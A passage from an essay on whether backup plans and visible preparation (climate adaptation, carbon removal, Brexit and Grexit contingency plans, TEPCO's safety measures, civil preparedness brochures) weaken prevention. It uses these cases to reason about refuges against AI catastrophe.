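This result is weak evidence about reassurance, because people read in the articles that coping with climate change would be expensive, which is an argument for preventing it. They did not read about a measure that would make warming less harmful. A comparable text about AI would describe how much a refuge costs and how few people it could hold, and its founders would be unlikely to advertise it that way.

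In 2021 Jan Urban and colleagues published five experiments, with about 4,800 people in four countries, on whether thinking about adaptation reduces support for mitigation. They used Bayesian statistics, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another and can therefore provide evidence that there is no effect. An ordinary significance test cannot distinguish a missing effect from one that the sample was too small to detect. In two experiments, people who had first thought about adaptation were more favourable to mitigation. Urban and colleagues concluded that adaptation and mitigation do not undermine each other.

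In the most recent experiment, *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (2025), Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers about cover crops, which are planted alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. Some farmers watched a 90-second video about how cover crops help to limit climate change, others watched one about how they protect the farmer's own land, and a control group watched nothing. Support for a national agreement to cut agricultural emissions was 54 per cent in the control group, 66 per cent after the mitigation video and 75 per cent after the adaptation video. Only the difference between the adaptation and control groups was statistically significant in the main analysis. Farmers who saw the adaptation video were also more worried about the local effects of climate change, which fits the risk salience explanation.

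The effect may be smaller than it looks. Before the videos, the adaptation group already rated the agreement 4.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.5 in the control group. Afterwards the averages were 4.9 and 4.5. The earlier difference could easily have arisen by chance, but the main analysis uses only the later answers, so much of the gap may have existed before anyone watched a video. More than a quarter of the farmers are also missing from that analysis.

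Byfuglien and colleagues then checked government records to see who had applied for a subsidy to plant cover crops that year. About 16 per cent of each group had applied, although 49 per cent had said they intended to. Most research on moral hazard relies on what people say they will support, and this result suggests that a change in stated support may not change what they do.

### Dividing a fixed budget

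In all these experiments, people could support both policies without giving up any of either. Gore's fear that adaptation "subtracted" from prevention is more plausible when money for one is taken from the other.

In *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024) asked 2,182 Germans to each divide €10 between mitigation projects around the world and adaptation projects in Germany. Participants could not keep any of the money, and the researchers turned one in ten of the decisions into real donations. Before choosing, most participants read about heatwaves, floods and droughts. Some texts described Germany in the current decade, and others described the whole world up to 2100. Each had a mild and an alarming version.

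| What participants read | Share of the €10 given to mitigation |
|---|---|
| Germany this decade, mild increase in extreme weather | 57.7% |
| Germany this decade, drastic increase | 53.3% |
| The world to 2100, mild increase | 55.1% |
| The world to 2100, drastic increase | 58.7% |
| No text about extreme weather | 53.0% |

Alarming people about the effects of climate change in Germany moved about 4 per cent of the money away from mitigation, while alarming them about its effects on the world moved a similar amount towards it. Both differences were statistically significant. In the Norwegian experiment, greater worry about local damage was associated with more support for mitigation, but those farmers did not have to give anything up. A protective measure that makes a danger more vivid may therefore raise support for prevention when people can have both prevention and protection, but raise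 support for more protection when they must choose between them.

The experiment cannot show that the fixed budget caused the shift, because every group had the same €10. To test this, researchers would have to give some participants a fixed sum and let others support each policy separately. The size of the shift is also uncertain. People who read no text gave mitigation almost exactly as much as those who read the alarming text about Germany, but the no-text group had only 188 members and differed somewhat from the others in age and gender, so the comparison is rough.

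Governments face a choice like this less often than the experiment suggests. A sea wall costs public money, but a carbon tax raises it, and a rule that closes coal plants costs the treasury little directly. Similarly, the cost of AI safety rules would fall mainly on developers, while a government refuge would need public funds. Charities face the choice more directly because they have to pay for both preparation and prevention from the same donations.

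### Politicians who prefer adaptation

For this worry, voters' opinions matter less than the conduct of the people who set emissions policy. Some politicians do support adaptation without mitigation. A draft paper by Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025), *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*, notes that the Republican governors of Florida and Texas, Ron DeSantis and Greg Abbott, have supported large programmes to withstand extreme weather without acknowledging a need to address climate change. The paper's survey of 1,516 Republicans in December 2024 found more support for adaptation than for mitigation, especially when the questions mentioned extreme weather and left out climate change.

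American conservatives had opposed emissions cuts for years before many of them took up adaptation, so adaptation probably did not cause their opposition, even though this looks like the substitution that Gore feared. Adaptation may still have made that opposition easier to defend, since a governor who has spent billions on flood protection can say that he is dealing with the problem. Bayes and colleagues acknowledge that talking about adaptation without mentioning climate change can undermine mitigation.

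In October 2025 Bill Gates published an essay, *Three tough truths about climate*, shortly before that year's UN climate conference. He argued that climate change would not end humanity and that too much attention to near-term emissions goals was taking resources away from better ways of improving lives. He wrote that health and prosperity were the best defence against a changing climate. He still wanted emissions to reach zero, and he had invested heavily in clean energy. President Donald Trump nevertheless claimed the essay as a victory over what he called the climate change hoax.

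Gates argued about priorities and did not say that adaptation made emissions cuts unnecessary. A campaigner in 1992 would have recognised the danger in his argument, which Trump, an opponent of climate policy, quickly used for another purpose. But Trump had ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement nine months earlier, so the essay gave him something to quote but did not change his policy.

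### How carbon removal makes room for emissions

Governments can use carbon removal to justify delay more easily than they can use adaptation, because removal counts towards the same target as emissions cuts. A sea wall reduces the damage from warming but does not bring a country closer to its emissions goal. Removal is also, strictly speaking, a late form of prevention, so it tests whether the promise of a future remedy weakens effort now, which is a different claim from the one about shelters.

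Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C. A temperature limit therefore implies an emissions budget, which is now about 1,000 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 2°C. Current emissions are about 40 billion tonnes a year. Suppose they fall in a straight line to zero, and a planner may also assume that machines or forests will later remove 500 billion tonnes.

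| | No removal assumed | Later removal assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Total the world can emit | 1,000 billion tonnes | 1,500 billion tonnes |
| Time until emissions reach zero | 50 years | 75 years |
| Required cut each year | 0.8 billion tonnes | 0.53 billion tonnes |
| Emissions 25 years from now | 20 billion tonnes | 26.7 billion tonnes |
| Extra warming if the removal never happens | none | about 0.2°C |

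A climate plan that includes carbon removal can meet the same temperature target on paper as one that doesn't. But with removal, temperatures may exceed the target for several decades before coming back down, and the plan depends on later governments paying for the removal.

The computer models that inform climate policy are often used to find the cheapest way to stay within a carbon budget, and they give less weight to future costs. If cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide today costs $50 and removing a tonne in fifty years will cost $200, the cheapest plan depends on the discount rate. At 5 per cent, which is common in these models, the future $200 counts as only $17 today, so it is cheaper to emit now and remove later. At 2 per cent it counts as $74, and cutting now is cheaper. Unless modellers include a chance that removal fails, they are assuming that a technology that barely exists is certain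 to work.

Kevin Anderson, a climate scientist at the University of Manchester, pointed out in 2015 that 344 of 400 modelled scenarios with at least an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C assumed large-scale carbon removal. People currently remove only about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by means other than planting and managing forests.

National plans have the same weakness if they set a single "net-zero" target, which lets a country balance its remaining emissions with removals. Suppose two countries each emit 400 million tonnes a year. One plans to cut this to 40 million by 2050 and remove 40 million, while the other plans to cut it to 120 million and remove 120 million. Both can announce a net-zero target for 2050. If only a quarter of the planned removal happens, the first country misses its target by 30 million tonnes a year and the second by 90 million.

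### The argument that removal deters cuts

Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson, then at Lancaster University, argued in *Nature Climate Change* in 2020 that this has happened repeatedly. They divide the history of international climate targets into five phases, from stabilising the climate to the temperature limits of the Paris Agreement. Each new formulation of the target came with new modelling methods and new promises about technology, from nuclear power early on to carbon removal more recently.

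They argue that the promise of a technology makes a distant target seem achievable without steep emissions cuts now. Modellers include the technology in their scenarios, and governments base policy on those scenarios and postpone the cuts. When the technology arrives late or on a small scale, the world has used up more of its carbon budget, so the next plan relies on an even larger promise. This can happen without dishonesty, since a minister can sincerely believe that the country is on course.

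McLaren also estimated how much harm this could do. He considered planned removal that replaces emissions cuts but never happens, side effects that raise emissions, and cuts that people abandon because they imagine removal will make up for them. Together these could add as much as 1.4°C of warming. The figure depends on his assumptions about how far governments would substitute removal for cuts, which is the point in dispute, so it is an estimate of how bad the effect could be, not of how large it has been.

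The mechanism resembles the false belief in the earlier worked model, in which a decision-maker cuts spending on prevention because of a shelter that turns out not to work. But there are also more innocent reasons to include carbon removal in climate plans. Some emissions, such as those from farming and long flights, are very hard to eliminate, so a plan to reach net zero needs some removal. Including removal may also have helped governments keep ambitious targets. If modellers had reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C without removal required impossibly fast emissions cuts, governments might have dropped the limit and cut less.

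McLaren, Markusson and other colleagues have proposed separate targets for emissions cuts and for removal, so that progress on one cannot hide a shortfall in the other. Sweden does something similar. Its law requires net-zero emissions by 2045, with emissions within the country at least 85 per cent below 1990 levels by then.

Governments can count carbon removal against emissions, but AI developers cannot currently count a refuge for survivors against the risk of catastrophe, because no safety rule lets them do less testing in return for funding a shelter. That could change if regulators set a limit on expected deaths, meaning the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A developer that claimed its emergency stockpiles would halve the death toll could then double the probability of a catastrophe and stay within the limit. A limit on the probability alone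 would prevent this.

### When research exposes a weak remedy

Daniel Bodansky, a legal scholar, and Andy Parker, who works on geoengineering policy, argue in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that research into a remedy can reduce misplaced confidence in it. They use the history of ocean iron fertilisation to support this.

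A shortage of iron limits the growth of algae in large parts of the ocean. Adding iron should make the algae bloom and absorb carbon dioxide from the air. When they die, some of the carbon should sink to the deep ocean and stay there for centuries. The science writer John Gribbin and the oceanographer John Martin proposed the idea in 1988.

Opponents of testing iron fertilisation said that even harmless field trials would start a slide towards deployment and distract people from cutting emissions. Scientists ran more than a dozen trials anyway. The results cast doubt on how much carbon the method would store and raised concerns about side effects, and policymakers and funders lost interest. Bodansky and Parker cite a survey in which fewer than 10 per cent of the experts who favour a mixture of removal methods would include iron fertilisation. They argue that without the trials, claims about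 the method would have gone untested, and a government might have tried it on a large scale in a panic.

The case is good evidence that research does not automatically build enthusiasm. It does not show what happens when a remedy passes its tests and people have better grounds for relying on it, and perhaps for relaxing. Bodansky and Parker accept that solar geoengineering might turn out to be feasible and safe. The case also does not show that the disappointment led to faster emissions cuts, since attention moved to other forms of carbon removal. That shift fits McLaren and Markusson's history, in which one promise tends to replace another.

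Some claims about refuges can also be tested on a small scale. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a large greenhouse complex in Arizona, for two years. The oxygen fell so far that the managers had to pump more in. A trial like this could correct exaggerated confidence in a refuge before anyone relied on it, but no trial can show whether a refuge would survive a hostile AI.

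### No record of what would have happened

Bodansky and Parker also use the UK as evidence that governments do not relax their efforts to cut emissions. In 2009 the Royal Society published a major report on climate intervention, and Parliament held an inquiry. The government funded three solar geoengineering projects, which ended in 2014. UK emissions fell by over 30 per cent between 2009 and 2021, and in 2019 the UK became the first major economy to set a legally binding net-zero target.

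Nobody knows what the UK would have done if ministers had never heard of solar geoengineering. Emissions fell by 30 per cent. Without the idea, they might have fallen by 40 per cent, in which case it did harm, or by 25 per cent, in which case it helped. Carbon removal complicates the example, because the UK can count removals that have not happened yet towards its net-zero target.

Measuring the effect of a backup plan requires comparing what happens with the plan to what happens without it, but we can observe only one of these outcomes. According to SRM360's *Facts and Myths*, this makes it impossible to know whether the growing attention to adaptation has reduced efforts to cut emissions.

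It is hard to test whether adaptation and carbon removal delay emissions cuts, because every possible comparison group has a flaw. Governments read the same international reports, so none has been cut off from the idea of adaptation or carbon removal. Countries that adapt most also differ from the rest in wealth and exposure to floods. A disaster may lead a government to build sea walls and tax carbon in the same year, which would make adaptation look helpful to mitigation. In other countries, ministers may build sea walls because they expect mitigation to fail, in which case weak emissions cuts would lead to adaptation, not result from it.

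Comparing emissions growth before and after the taboo on discussing adaptation lifted can't isolate the taboo's effect either, because other things changed too. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew by roughly 2 per cent a year between 1992 and 2007, while the taboo was in force, and by about 1 per cent a year afterwards. But a financial crisis began in 2008, solar panels became much cheaper, and the Chinese economy eventually slowed.

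Historians can look for other evidence, such as cabinet papers in which officials recommend postponing a carbon tax because carbon removal will compensate for the delay. Such papers would be much stronger evidence than a survey of voters, since they would concern the people who made the decision. But they might not show whether the prospect of removal persuaded the officials or whether they wanted a delay anyway and chose the most respectable reason. If they wanted a delay anyway, a ban on discussing removal would have led them to look for another excuse.

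## What visible preparation tells others about the danger

People who hear about a shelter learn something about its builder, even if the shelter will never protect them. If the builder works on AI, they may think they have also learned something about AI. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows when a shelter is good evidence that its builders expect prevention to fail.

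### How much a shelter reveals

An observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the insiders at an AI company expect prevention to fail. She believes that insiders who expect failure build a shelter 60 per cent of the time, and that others build one 20 per cent of the time out of general caution. Then she learns that this company's insiders have built one.

Among 100 companies like this, she would expect insiders at 20 to be pessimists, and 12 of those groups to build. Insiders at the other 80 are not pessimists, but 16 of those groups build anyway. That makes 28 shelters, of which pessimists built 12, or 43 per cent. Bayes' rule does the same sum in one line:

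P(expect failure | shelter) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

Her estimate has more than doubled, but she should still think it more likely than not that these insiders do not expect to fail.

The result depends on her starting estimate and on the ratio between the two building rates, which here is three to one. If cautious insiders build shelters no matter what they expect, the ratio is one to one and she learns nothing from the shelters. The table shows how her 20 per cent estimate would change with other building rates, all invented.

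| What the observer sees | How often insiders who expect failure do this | How often other insiders do this | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shelter, as in the example | 60% | 20% | 43% |
| No shelter | 40% | 80% | 11% |
| A shelter that cautious people build regardless | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| A few weeks' food in the cellar | 90% | 75% | 23% |
| A very expensive shelter | 30% | 3% | 71% |
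| A hidden shelter that a journalist exposes | 30% | 2% | 79% |

Finding no shelter is mildly reassuring, but a campaign to discourage shelters could remove that reassurance. If critics shamed everyone into not building, the observer would learn nothing from the absence of a shelter, and her estimate of the danger would stay at 20 per cent. She would also be spared the bad news of finding one.

Expensive preparations are stronger evidence that the buyer takes the danger seriously, because few people spend a fortune on something they think they will never need. But the expense has to be large relative to the buyer's wealth. A bunker that would ruin a middle manager may be a minor purchase for a billionaire, who might buy one on a whim, so it is much weaker evidence of the billionaire's beliefs.

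Secrecy weakens the signal until somebody discovers the shelter. In the last row of the table, insiders who expect failure hide half of their shelters, while the others hide a tenth of theirs. An announced shelter would then raise the observer's estimate to only 29 per cent. Seeing no shelter would also reassure her less than before, because she knows that some builders hide theirs. A leak revealing a hidden shelter would alarm her far more than an announcement.

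How much the builder knows also matters, because the table covers only what insiders believe, and they may be wrong. If the observer thinks a catastrophe is 30 per cent likely when insiders expect failure and 5 per cent likely when they do not, her overall estimate starts at 10 per cent, and seeing the shelter raises it to about 16 per cent. If she thinks the insiders know no more than she does, their pessimism should not change her estimate. An AI company's chief scientist probably knows more than she does about the technology, but not necessarily about whether governments will control it.

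People may also count the same evidence several times. If the observer is judging the mood of the whole industry, three shelters that three companies built independently would raise her estimate from 20 to 87 per cent. If two of the companies were copying the first, her estimate should rise only to 43 per cent. News articles that list one founder's bunker after another make this mistake easy.

### Three things a shelter can mean

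Even an observer who reasons correctly has to judge what a shelter's builders believe. The shelter may mean that the danger is real, that the builders expect to fail at preventing it, or that they will be safe while everyone else is not.

A shelter can be worth building even if its builders don't expect prevention to fail, just as most people who buy fire insurance don't expect a fire. If an executive would pay $100 million to survive a catastrophe, and a $1 million shelter has an even chance of saving her, it is worth buying once she thinks the catastrophe is more than 2 per cent likely. Her purchase shows that her estimate is above 2 per cent, but not that it is anywhere near 50.

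The builders' other actions can help observers tell these two messages apart. Someone who had given up on prevention would probably stop paying for it. If insiders who expect failure are half as likely as other insiders to spend heavily on prevention, seeing a builder do so should lower the observer's estimate from 43 per cent to 27. The foundation in the opening example could therefore soften its message by announcing a larger grant for prevention on the same day.

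The message that the builders will be safe is about their motives. An executive may be optimistic about AI and still have less to lose than the public, because a larger share of what the executive stands to lose is protected. A bunker for the company's board suggests this, but a refuge that chooses its hundred residents by lottery does not. People can also interpret shelters in other ways, as nuclear strategists did when they saw them as preparation to strike first. Ilya Sutskever reportedly wanted a bunker because governments would covet the technology, which fits none of the three messages.

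### No plan for a Leave vote

Authorities have sometimes held back preparation because they feared what people would infer from it. Before Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union on 23 June 2016, the government campaigned to stay. Only the Treasury and the Bank of England made formal plans for a vote to leave.

Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, told MPs on the Foreign Affairs Committee two weeks later that ministers had discussed before the campaign whether to plan for a vote to leave, and decided it was not appropriate (transcript in *Foreign Policy Developments July 2016*, 2016). Opponents were already dismissing warnings about leaving as scaremongering. He thought that if departments had written about the consequences and the papers had leaked, people would have seen them as "an unwarranted intervention" in the campaign.

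Hammond feared voters would think the government was trying to frighten them. He did not say they would think it expected to lose, so his concern differed from that of shelter critics. The UK in a Changing Europe, an academic research network, told Parliament that limits on government activity during the campaign had made ministers so nervous about any sign of planning that they encouraged the best-placed people to do nothing.

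Crispin Blunt, who chaired the committee, pointed out that civil servants prepare for a possible new government before every general election, and that none of that work leaks. Officials do it whatever the polls show, so even a leak would not suggest that ministers expected to lose.

The committee later called the decision "gross negligence". The MPs thought it had worsened the uncertainty after the vote and made the new government's task substantially harder, according to Foster's *Brexit* (2016), a report for a civil service magazine. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Implications of Leaving the EU for UK's role in the World* (2016), Oliver Letwin, the minister in charge of preparations after the vote, said officials now had to assemble a team, establish facts such as which tariffs each industry might face, and write options papers for the cabinet, all by 9 September. They also had to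 find trade negotiators, because the EU had been negotiating on Britain's behalf.

Jeremy Heywood, the head of the civil service, played down the damage. In evidence to the MPs who oversee public administration (PACAC, *Lessons Learned from the EU Referendum*, 2016), he said the prime minister had not wanted officials to talk to the Leave campaign or draw up elaborate plans. But Heywood's senior team held an away-day in the last month of the campaign, probably without the prime minister's knowledge, and discussed ideas such as a separate trade department. He doubted he could usefully have done much more, since Leave campaigners had no agreed plan to prepare for. The ban could also have been tighter. Before Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, he said, the civil service did "zero work" on a vote to leave the United Kingdom.

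Heywood's defence is convincing about strategy, which only a new prime minister could decide, but less convincing about the facts, since the list of tariffs would have been the same under any prime minister. Britain therefore lost perhaps two months of groundwork through the silence, along with some confidence at home and abroad. It is much harder to say whether the silence made the eventual terms of departure worse, as Britain did not formally begin the process of leaving until March 2017.

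Letwin said that the chancellor and the governor of the Bank of England had made it clear before the vote that they were preparing for market turmoil. Share prices and the pound fell sharply after the result, but the markets kept working, and both Letwin and Heywood credited the planning for that. Ministers disclosed this backup plan without any obvious harm, though a plan to steady the markets is less provocative than a government paper on the costs of leaving.

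PACAC later recommended that civil servants prepare for both outcomes of any future referendum. A standing rule, like the one for elections, would stop voters from treating preparations as a sign of what ministers expected. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee Report* (2017) rejected the recommendation, leaving each government to decide for itself.

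By then Blunt was arguing that preparation could send a useful message. The government had threatened to walk away from the negotiations if the EU offered a bad deal, and having a fallback would be evidence to the EU that the threat was serious. The Independent quoted a statement in which he said that planning for no deal "reinforces that stance".

### A secret plan for Greece

During the euro crisis, officials had a stronger reason for secrecy, because news of their plan could have helped cause the event they were planning for. If Greece had left the euro, it would probably have converted bank deposits into a new drachma. Protothema's *Sto Xiliosto* (2026), a Greek news report on a documentary about the crisis, puts the new currency's expected fall in value at 60 to 80 per cent overnight.

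A saver with €10,000 in a Greek bank would then have had money worth €2,000 to €4,000. If she valued the trouble and risk of theft from taking out the cash at €100, withdrawing it made sense once she thought a Greek exit more than 1 or 2 per cent likely. A rumour could raise her estimate above that, and if enough savers reacted the same way, the banks would collapse and Greece might have to leave the euro.

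On Friday 15 June 2012, two days before an election, Greeks withdrew more than €3 billion from their banks, about 1.5 per cent of the country's annual output. At that rate Greece would have run out of banknotes within a day or two, according to a Financial Times article reprinted on the blog The Greek Crisis (2014). The article, *Inside Europe's Plan Z* (Spiegel, 2014), revealed that a small group of EU and International Monetary Fund officials had spent months planning for the collapse of the Greek banks, and that almost nobody in Greek politics knew.

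To keep their 2012 plan for a Greek exit secret, EU officials filed it under the name "Croatia's Accession to the European Union", according to Dendrinou and Varvitsioti's *The EU had to plan for worst when Greece almost ran out*. Officials reopened it in June 2015, when negotiations over Greece's debts were again close to failure. By then the planning had extended to humanitarian relief and food rations, according to in.gr's *EU had planned humanitarian relief, food rations for Greece after Grexit* (2019). The Greek government was also thinking about a forced exit, and Strohschneider's *Who was planning a coup* (2016) explains that it too kept quiet because it feared how savers, businesses and speculators would react.

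Accounts differ on how much the planners wrote down. To Vima reports that they compiled no documents and exchanged no emails about the plan. But O'Reilly's *An argument and a plan*, an extract from a book of the Financial Times articles, describes a 20-page table of actions that IMF staff drew up, including switching off all cash machines and restoring border controls. Thomas Wieser, one of the officials in charge, also brought a thick file up from his cellar for the documentary. An earlier Protothema article reported a denial that European institutions had ever studied an exit in a coordinated way.

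Greece stayed in the euro, so nobody found out how much harm the secrecy would have done. The Greek officials who would have carried out the plan could not rehearse it, and Athens and Brussels could not easily compare ideas. The planners also gave up on printing a new drachma, for what To Vima calls practical reasons. Enough banknotes for a whole country would have been very hard to print secretly, so secrecy may have ruled out the most useful preparation.

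It is also hard to know how much the secrecy achieved. Savers withdrew their money in June 2012 while the plan was still hidden, because they could see the danger without it. Still, the planners had good reason to be careful, since a leak on that Friday might have emptied the banks. A refuge from AI does not create the same problem, because an ordinary person who hears about it has no way to protect herself that also makes the catastrophe more likely, as withdrawing savings does in a bank run.

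### Why TEPCO stopped preparing

TEPCO, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where a tsunami knocked out the power supply on 11 March 2011 and three reactors melted down. Severe-accident measures are a form of preparedness: equipment and procedures that limit the damage once a reactor's normal safety systems have failed. TEPCO added some between 1994 and 2002, including vents to relieve pressure and links that let reactors share emergency generators, and then stopped adding them.

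TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) gives the company's reasons for not acknowledging before the disaster that more safety measures were needed. The company thought this would make it "very difficult to explain that current nuclear power stations were sufficiently safe" and would help people who were suing to have a plant's permit revoked. An earlier presentation by its reform task force, TEPCO (2012), adds that managers feared alarming the towns around the plants, strengthening the anti-nuclear movement, and having to shut reactors down until the new measures were in place.

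These managers reasoned much like the observer with the shelter. Because the industry had insisted that its plants were safe, the public would have struggled to see new equipment for handling a meltdown as anything but a sign of danger. If the industry had always admitted some risk, the same equipment would have looked routine. TEPCO seems to have learned this lesson, since its reform plan commits it to saying consistently that nuclear power is never absolutely safe.

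If a rule had required the equipment at every plant, people would also have learned less from it about the danger at any one plant. The Japanese government had considered such a rule, but the electricity companies' federation, which included TEPCO, strongly opposed it, partly because it expected the rule to count against operators in court.

The silence may have made the accident worse. TEPCO believes that if it had kept up with foreign practice after 2002, it might have reduced the effects of the accident quickly. In 1999, for example, a flood had cut power at the Blayais plant in France. TEPCO looked into the causes but paid little attention to how easily water could disable every power source at once. It says it was passive partly because it feared losing its permit or facing a long shutdown.

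Fear of what preparation would tell the public was only one of TEPCO's many reasons for not preparing, however. The company also wanted to avoid the cost and extra work, and it says the root cause was its belief that a total loss of power was very unlikely. Some lapses had nothing to do with public opinion. In 2002, for example, American regulators ordered plants to prepare for terrorist attacks with measures much like those that Fukushima's workers later improvised with fire engines and batteries, but TEPCO's staff did not notice the order. TEPCO was also in disgrace when it gave its reasons, and worry about public anxiety may have sounded better than worry about money, though it admitted to both.

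### Brochures and emergency kits in Europe

Some European governments now take the opposite approach and tell everyone to prepare. In November 2024 Sweden's civil contingencies agency began sending a brochure, *In Case of Crisis or War*, to about five million households. It advises people to store food and water and explains what to do in an attack. It also says that Sweden would never surrender and that any claim otherwise is false. In March 2025 the European Commission published a preparedness strategy that encourages households to keep at least 72 hours of supplies.

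Both campaigns give advice to everyone, so neither suggests that officials will be safe while the public is not. People are more likely to conclude from them that the danger is real. Sweden sent out similar brochures during the Second World War and the Cold War, then stopped for decades before reviving them in 2018. If the agency had posted one every year since 1943, readers would have learned almost nothing about the risk of war from another.

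There is little good evidence on whether these campaigns raised fear, reduced trust or made people expect war. Surveys before and after each launch would not settle it, because other events could also have made people more afraid of war in those weeks. Sweden began sending out its brochure on 18 November 2024, at about the same time as two data cables under the Baltic Sea were cut, and several governments suspected sabotage. The Commission published its strategy a few weeks after the United States paused military aid to Ukraine.

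The Swedish agency delivered its brochure over about two weeks, so researchers could in principle have compared households that had it with those still waiting. But that comparison would have measured only the effect of reading the brochure. The signal was the government's decision to send it, and the whole country learned of that decision from the news at the same time.

In January 2024 Carl-Oskar Bohlin, Sweden's minister for civil defence, told a conference that war could come to the country and urged people to prepare faster. A children's helpline received a surge of calls from worried children, and shops reported a rush on radios and water containers. Because Bohlin had stated the danger outright, the reaction shows how people can respond to an official warning, not what they infer from preparations alone. The adults who bought water containers were presumably frightened too, but they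 must have thought that something could help.

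## Whether expecting failure weakens effort

Critics predict that people who take a shelter as a sign that experts expect to fail will put less effort into prevention. Dana Farnsworth made this claim in 1962, when he said that fallout shelters were making defeatists of Americans. But people who learn how worried the experts are may instead demand action.

### Two kinds of pessimism

Someone can think a catastrophe is likely and still believe that effort would make it much less likely. The earlier worked model shows why this matters when the decision-maker has no shelter and only the beliefs about the danger and prevention change.

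| What the decision-maker believes | Probability of catastrophe with no prevention | Remaining risk that each billion removes | Spending on prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50% | about 10% | 16.1 billion |
| The danger is greater | 80% | about 10% | 20.8 billion |
| Prevention works half as well | 50% | about 5% | 18.3 billion |
| Prevention works a quarter as well | 50% | about 2.5% | 8.9 billion |
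| Prevention works a fifth as well | 50% | about 2% | nothing |

A decision-maker who thinks the danger has grown spends more on prevention. One who thinks prevention works half as well as they once believed also spends more, because reducing the risk takes more money and the loss would still be enormous. Spending falls only when prevention seems very weak.

The effect of the experts' gloom therefore depends on what people think caused it. People have reason to work harder if they think AI has turned out to be more dangerous than anyone realised, but reason to stop if they think the experts have tried everything and nothing works.

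### Threat and efficacy

Real people also get frightened, which the model leaves out. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model to explain why frightening health campaigns sometimes change behaviour and sometimes fail. It describes a person's response to a warning in four steps.

1. She judges the threat, meaning how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems minor, she ignores the warning.
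2. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and considers the recommended action. She asks whether it would work (response efficacy) and whether she could do it (self-efficacy).
3. If she answers yes to both, she tries to control the danger by taking the action, and more fear makes her more likely to do so.
4. If she answers no to either, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the messenger is manipulating her.

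A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung may call a helpline if he thinks he can quit, but he may look away if he has already failed five times.

The hypothetical foundation's press release presents the danger as serious enough to justify a shelter but recommends nothing readers can do about it. On Witte's account, many readers who believe the warning will stop thinking about the subject or dismiss the foundation as cranks. Adding a paragraph about a safety bill and how to support it should help, but less than a helpline helps a smoker, because one letter to a politician rarely changes a law.

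The evidence supports the first three steps better than the fourth. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour modestly in the intended direction. The messages worked better when they also told people they could carry out the recommended action, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which the messages backfired. Most of these studies concerned health, where people can usually protect themselves, so a warning about AI might work less well.

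### The cost of making a backup plan

The best-known evidence that preparing for failure weakens effort is *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit* (Shin and Milkman, 2016). In each of its four experiments, participants unscrambled sentences and could earn a small reward for doing well. Before starting, some of them had to think about what they would do if they missed the reward. When the reward was a free snack, for instance, they thought of other ways to find free food on campus.

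| Reward | People recruited | Sentences solved without a backup plan | Sentences solved with a backup plan | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy bar | 160 | 4.48 | 4.21 | 0.3 |
| Skipping a five-minute study | 119 | 7.23 | 6.67 | 0.6 |
| Skipping a five-minute study | 368 | 7.14 | 6.80 | 0.3 |
| One dollar | 134 | 3.32 | 2.38 | 0.5 |

A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary from person to person. Researchers usually call a gap of 0.2 standard deviations small and 0.5 medium.

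Shin and Milkman think a backup plan makes people expect failure to hurt less, so they want success less and don't try as hard. In the last experiment, people with a backup plan rated their desire for the dollar 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale. This difference in desire accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the gap in performance. However, they gave the ratings after the task, and some who had done badly may have told themselves they never cared about the dollar.

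Expecting failure does not seem to explain the result. In a separate test with 121 people, those who made a backup plan rated their chance of earning the reward no lower than the others did.

The effect may also be smaller than the table suggests. Three of the four gaps only narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance. Even if the true effects were as large as the measured ones, experiments of these sizes would all have found significant effects only about one time in seven. The test statistics also imply that the two online comparisons included fewer people than they would have if everyone recruited had been randomly assigned and counted. If people who had to make a plan were more likely to drop out or be excluded, that may be why the groups differed. No independent team appears to have published a direct replication.

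A related paper, *First evidence for the backup plan paradox*, reports five studies, most of them correlational. In the first, 160 people could prepare a crib sheet, and those who felt they had put more work into it were more likely to use it, although more work did not make it more useful. In simulated negotiations, people who had invested in a fallback sometimes did worse because they switched to it. A refuge offers little such temptation, because nobody can use it instead of preventing the catastrophe. A plan to contain a runaway AI system might be more tempting, because a government could treat it as a substitute for testing the system before release.

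Shin and Milkman cite earlier experiments that point the opposite way, in which people became more committed to a goal when they thought of additional ways to reach it. A student who wants an academic job gains motivation from noticing that a second kind of department might hire her, but may lose some by planning for a job in industry. By analogy, a second line of defence against loss of control should strengthen motivation, while a refuge could weaken it because it serves a different and lesser goal.

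### From one person to a government

In these experiments, the same person made the backup plan, did the work and received the reward. A government divides these roles, and the officials who stockpile food and those who test AI models may work in different departments and never read each other's plans. Another department's food stockpile gives a model tester little reason to want success less.

In the second experiment, a third group read a list of easy ways to save five minutes but did not have to make a plan. They solved an average of 7.18 sentences, almost the same as the 7.23 solved by people who had read nothing. Shin and Milkman suggest that seeing someone else's backup plans is not enough to do harm. Most people who hear about a refuge are likewise seeing someone else's backup plan, not making their own.

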